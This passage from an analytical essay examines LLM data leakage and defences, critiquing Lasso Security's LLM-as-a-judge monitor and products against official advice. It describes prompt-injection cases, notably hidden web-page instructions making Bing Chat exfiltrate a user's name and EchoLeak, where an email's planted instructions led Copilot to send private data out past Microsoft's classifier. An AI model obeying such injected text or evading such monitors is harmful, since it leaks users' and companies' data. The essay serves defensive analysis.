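Attackers have also become faster. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI agents to search GitHub for secrets and then act inside victims' systems. In one case, an agent began taking data five minutes after it started searching, according to Help Net Security's GitGuardian-sponsored article *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). Owners are much slower to remove exposed secrets. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that credentials exposed on websites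 stayed public for 12 months on average and that only about 10% disappeared in the first month.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding assistant, tells users to stop the task and cancel or replace an exposed credential before doing anything else. They should then save the records that show where the credential went, and only after that remove it from files and logs. Deleting the line that contains the key is not enough, because the repository's history keeps the earlier version.

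### Dror's other lessons

In Lasso's press release, Dror said companies must assume that data leaving their network, "even if public only momentarily", can end up in search engines and language models, "making it permanently accessible". The assumption is sensible. Truffle Security's snapshot closed on 7 August 2025, so an owner who hid a repository the next day was too late to keep it out. But "permanently" goes too far, because search engines update and delete their copies. Some briefly public pages are also never copied, although an owner can't find out which ones.

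Lasso also tells companies to know what their systems index and retrieve. A company can control what its own RAG system retrieves by removing a document from the index when its permissions change. It has much less control over Bing, so Lasso's advice to "control every bit of data" that leaves the company is not very practical.

The advice to keep secrets out of repositories is sound and should apply to private repositories too. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An internal repository that a company publishes by accident, as Lasso did, is therefore more likely to contain a working key than one meant to be public.

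None of this helps much with the knowledge leakage that worries Dror most. A company can cancel a leaked key in minutes, but it can't do that with a product plan or original code. It can ask Bing to remove the copy, and then it has to plan as though a competitor has already read it.

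## Prompt injection, and using one model to check another

The leaks described so far were mostly accidents, such as an employee pasting too much into a chatbot or a shared folder being left open. In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately writes text that makes a model depart from its intended instructions, and the model may then reveal data. *Decoding LLM Prompt Injections* (Dror, 2023) called the technique "easy to execute, hard to prevent" and described two forms.

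In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who might type something into a support chatbot that overrides its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for how it should behave. In indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read for somebody else, such as a web page or a document. In Dror's example, researchers put an instruction in small type on a web page. Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page, got the user's name and passed it on through a link. Dror worried more about indirect injection because the attacker never has to interact with the chatbot.

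Both forms work because nothing in how an LLM processes text separates the developer's instructions from the material the model is supposed to work on. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text it has received. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, and programmers fixed it by making the database treat a user's text strictly as data. David C thinks LLMs may never get an equivalent fix.

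### Manipulation as a way to get data

Dror had changed his priorities by January 2025, when he argued in *New Challenges for AppSec* (Dror, 2025) that the industry was fixated on data leakage although "the more pressing concern" was the manipulation of applications. An attacker might overload a system or change which transactions it approves. But his first example is changing an application's output so that it reveals proprietary data. Leakage can be a result of manipulation, so the two concerns overlap more than he suggests.

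Dror considers the system prompt a weak point. It is in plain language, so anyone who gets the model to repeat it can understand it. It may also describe how the business works. The people who write it are often data scientists with no security training. OWASP added system prompt leakage to its list of LLM risks in 2025. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition widened the entry to cover any hidden context an attacker can read back.

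He advises companies to treat system prompts as seriously as code, anticipate edge cases and define precise limits. That should reduce ordinary misbehaviour, but a limit written into a prompt is still only text, and other text can override it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the SANS training institute take the same view of AI agents, which are systems in which a model plans a task and carries out the steps with tools such as email. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports their view that instructions in a prompt are suggestions and that the real control is to deny access by default.

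OWASP's 2026 edition gives mixed support to the idea that manipulation is more pressing than leakage. Practitioners ranked injection first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents. Disclosure of sensitive information came second, and the recorded incidents matched that ranking. OWASP says few clean cases of injection reach a public database because companies fight it hard. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were simply rare. The case for putting manipulation first therefore depends more on how much data one attack could take than on how often attacks happen.

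### EchoLeak

In the same month as Dror's article, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing it in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3.

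*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack that required only sending an employee an email, which the employee did not have to click on. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with company documents, follow the email's instructions and send private data to the attacker. Microsoft had a classifier for catching such instructions, but the attack evaded it. Researchers found the flaw, so EchoLeak is evidence that the attack was possible, but not that a criminal ever used it.

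Correct file permissions would not have prevented it, because Copilot was working for an employee who was allowed to read the documents. Lasso's context-based access control might not have helped either, because the employee's question was innocent.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, traces this kind of data theft to three things together: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. The theft fails if any one of them is missing. He had already seen related attacks on a dozen products.

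### A judge between the user and the model

Dror's main answer is for companies to verify everything they send to AI and everything they get back. He said this at a conference in 2025, where he called AI a "statistical machine", according to CTech's *AI can go off track*. *LLM as a Judge* (Dror, 2025), published that December, describes how to do this with a second language model, the judge, which assesses the first model's prompts and outputs against a written policy. The judge takes its rules in ordinary English, like Lasso's policy tool of May 2024.

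A proxy, which is a program between the user and the main model, first captures each prompt, answer or tool call and records who sent it and from which application. Fast checks then scan the text using patterns, small classifiers and a measure of randomness, which helps because an access key looks more random than a word. The judge then reads the text together with the policy and returns a verdict, its confidence and a reason. The verdict can be to allow the text, block it, send it for review, or redact it, which means removing or masking the sensitive parts and letting the rest through. The gateway or application carries out the verdict and can also warn the user or suspend their access. The system logs everything so that staff can find mistakes and retune the judge.

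Two of Dror's examples would go through the stages roughly like this.

| Stage | A request for the full client list | A message containing a nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Records the user, application and text | Records the user, application and text |
| Fast checks | Find nothing | Flag a possible US social security number |
| Judge | Compares the request with the policy on client data | Reads the words around the number |
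| Verdict | Block or review, unless the policy allows this user to have the list | Redact if it comes from a personnel record, allow if it is an ID in a web address |
| Action and log | Stops or holds the request and records why | Masks the digits or sends the message unchanged, and records why |

Dror is right that a simple DLP tool would miss the request for the client list, because the request contains no client data. But the tool can also check the answer, and a list full of email addresses is easy to match. He also writes that the judge would classify the intent as harmful. The request alone can't establish that, since a sales director preparing a mailing might type the same words. The proxy has the user's identity, so a policy could treat the director and a temporary worker differently, but somebody would have to write that distinction into it, and Dror's simplified sample policy doesn't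 include one. His sample has the judge look for text that contains secrets or client data, or that is meant to override the system's instructions. Read literally, it would let the request through and catch only the answer.

The nine-digit number shows the method's value better. Unlike a payment card number, a social security number has no checksum digit, so a pattern can't reliably distinguish one from an order number, but the surrounding words usually can. The judge only helps if the company sets up the fast checks to pass doubtful cases on to it, rather than block every nine-digit number themselves. But this means running the slower, more expensive judge more often.

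Dror also wants the judge to look at whole conversations. A user might start with harmless questions, move on to technical details of the system, and then ask for the answers as a spreadsheet. No single message would set off a pattern check, but an experienced security analyst might find the sequence suspicious, and a judge with access to the history could flag it too.

### Errors, delay and cost

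Dror concedes that the judge has the weaknesses of any other LLM. It can miss a real leak or block safe content. Attackers can also aim injections at the judge, a risk that *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes too. A second model doubles or triples the computing cost of each request. If a company writes its policy into a prompt and doesn't update it, the judge will keep enforcing old rules.

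His article mentions "measurable accuracy benchmarks" but doesn't give any. The nearest published figures are for a different Lasso product, which looks for unusual behaviour by agents. The Hacker News' *Lasso Security · AI Security Platform for Agentic AI* (2026), an awards page, credits that product with 98.6% accuracy and a false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags) of 1.4%.

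Suppose a judge had the same false-positive rate and checked 100,000 harmless requests. It would wrongly flag 1,400 of them, and staff would need about 117 hours to spend five minutes on each. If 100 harmful requests also arrived and the judge caught every one, staff would have 1,500 alerts, of which only one in fifteen would be real. A false alarm disrupts work less when the system redacts text than when it blocks the request, because the employee can usually carry on with the rest of the text.

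The published accuracy of 98.6% and false positive rate of 1.4% also add up to 100%, which is suspicious. The first figure means that 1.4% of all cases were errors, while the second covers only harmless cases. Both can be right only if the product also missed 1.4% of the real anomalies, or if the test contained none. The two error rates could have been equal, but somebody may have just subtracted one figure from 100 to get the other.

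Dror writes that users will notice a check that takes 300 to 500 milliseconds. In Lasso's own benchmark, a typical judge on commercial infrastructure takes 300 to 1,500 milliseconds, while Lasso's takes 70 to 200. Dror calls this a 5- to 10-fold improvement, but the ratio is about 4.3 at the fast ends of the two ranges and 7.5 at the slow ends. The improvement is large if the benchmark is fair, but "5–10×" is generous, and Dror doesn't say which models or texts Lasso tested. Checking both the prompt and the answer doubles the delay, to 140 to 400 milliseconds with Lasso's judge, which overlaps with the range Dror says users will notice.

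Dror also says that Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, limits customers to two calls a second, while Lasso supports more than 200. He gives no source for the AWS figure. He first says Bedrock "typically" allows "around two" calls a second per account, but later drops both qualifiers. Two calls a second would be 172,800 a day, which is plenty for a small firm but far too few for a large one. Cloud providers' limits usually vary with the model and the customer, so a buyer should check its own account's limit before accepting the comparison.

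### Intent Deputy and LEAP

In February 2026 Lasso launched Intent Deputy, a product for agents. It profiles each agent's normal behaviour and uses the session history to look for departures from it. In Lasso Security's release, Dror said the question was whether an action is "aligned with the agent's authorized purpose". His example was a marketing agent that suddenly starts writing code, which he said is often drift and not malice.

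That example is easy because code is so far from marketing. An invoicing agent is a harder case because its job is to email financial details to people outside the company. If an attacker tricks it into sending an invoice to the wrong address, the action looks much like its ordinary work. EchoLeak posed some of the same difficulty, because Copilot is meant to search an employee's files.

Lasso claims that Intent Deputy detects 99.83% of threats in under 50 milliseconds and is 570 times more cost-effective than comparable cloud guardrails, the checks that companies place around a model. The release doesn't describe the tests. The awards page instead uses the 570 figure for speed, with the product blocking threats in under 50 milliseconds "at 570x the speed of legacy solutions". If Intent Deputy took the full 50 milliseconds, the older products would need 28.5 seconds for each check, whereas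 Dror gave 1.5 seconds as the slow end for a typical judge. The awards page is probably wrong, since Lasso's own website also uses the figure for cost.

LEAP followed in September 2026. It runs on ordinary processors and doesn't use the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs. Lasso says it makes each decision in under five milliseconds and handles thousands of times as much traffic as existing guardrails, though SiliconANGLE notes that the benchmarks are Lasso's own. A second engine, RAPID, uses a language model for the small share of cases that must be judged against a written policy. Lasso says many companies inspect only part of their traffic because of the cost of running a large model on all of it.

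Dror criticized rival methods in *Lasso launches AI guardrail LEAP & raises USD $30m* (Mitchell, 2026). He said reasoning models are "expensive and built for deliberation", not for continuous monitoring. He called having agents oversee other agents "great, unless you are the one paying the bill", and said it was "just not feasible" with millions of prompts and actions.

Nine months earlier, Dror had promoted something close to that. In his December article, he calls the judge a "guardian agent" and says every prompt, plugin call and output passes through it. But he also puts fast checks first to reduce the load, and claims that Lasso's small models cut the cost by an order of magnitude, so LEAP continues an existing plan. Still, his September criticism applies to his own December description as well as to his competitors.

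The new design also depends heavily on the first engine. Mitchell reports that traffic goes to LEAP first and that harder cases then go to RAPID. If LEAP mistakes a hard case for an easy one and lets it through, it never reaches the language model. LEAP should have little trouble with a card number, but it would have to classify a product plan written in ordinary words as difficult. The launch reports give no figure for how often it does so.

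### Detecting attacks or limiting access

David C's article, published the day after Dror's piece on the judge, gives very different advice. He says developers can't rely on a model to recognise an injection, so they should concentrate on fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not have a good use for an LLM. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Dror admitted that no system is completely accurate, but ended by saying that Lasso's was built to "stop the most sophisticated LLM-targeted attacks".

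The arithmetic supports David C here, because an attacker can keep trying. If Lasso's figure of 99.83% detection is right and each attempt has an independent 0.17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9983^1000, or about 82%. Real attempts are not independent. A company that notices the first few can shut the attacker out, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than this calculation suggests. The same detector is much more useful against accidents, because an employee who pastes a budget by mistake isn't trying to get past it.

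Limiting access, by contrast, works however a request is phrased. A support chatbot that can read only the logged-in customer's record can't produce the full client list. David C recommends that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, Copilot could not have searched an employee's private files while reading a stranger's email. The rule resembles the one Bhatt and colleagues proposed for replies between Alice and Bob. David C also points developers to research from Google and the Swiss university ETH on systems designed to contain an injection.

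Other official advice in 2026 was similar. In August the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier uses, it recommended running agents in isolated environments, blocking network connections by default where possible and using short-lived credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). OWASP tells developers to assume someone will eventually get past the model's instructions. Steve Wilson, who founded its list, called for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do" in a release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026).

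These limits make agents less useful. Copilot is useful largely because it can read incoming email and company files together, and a strict version of the privilege rule would stop it from answering many emails properly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, goes further and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Many companies that buy agents will want to use them for riskier or more sensitive work.

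The same guidance also recommends filters for prompt injection and a second agent, similar to Dror's judge, that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent acts. It supports his complaint about static permissions, warning that fixed role checks often miss the context of an agent's decisions. But it says input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks, and recommends combining them with strict limits on access.

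In his 2023 article, Dror also advised companies to set "clear trust boundaries" by restricting the systems and services an LLM can reach, and called this key to successful deployment. His two 2025 articles don't list this among their remedies, although it would have been at least as useful against EchoLeak as a better classifier.

Access limits do much less to prevent the leak Dror started with, in which a designer pastes next year's range into a public chatbot. The designer already knows the plans and needs them for work, so the company can only block the chatbot or check what the designer sends.
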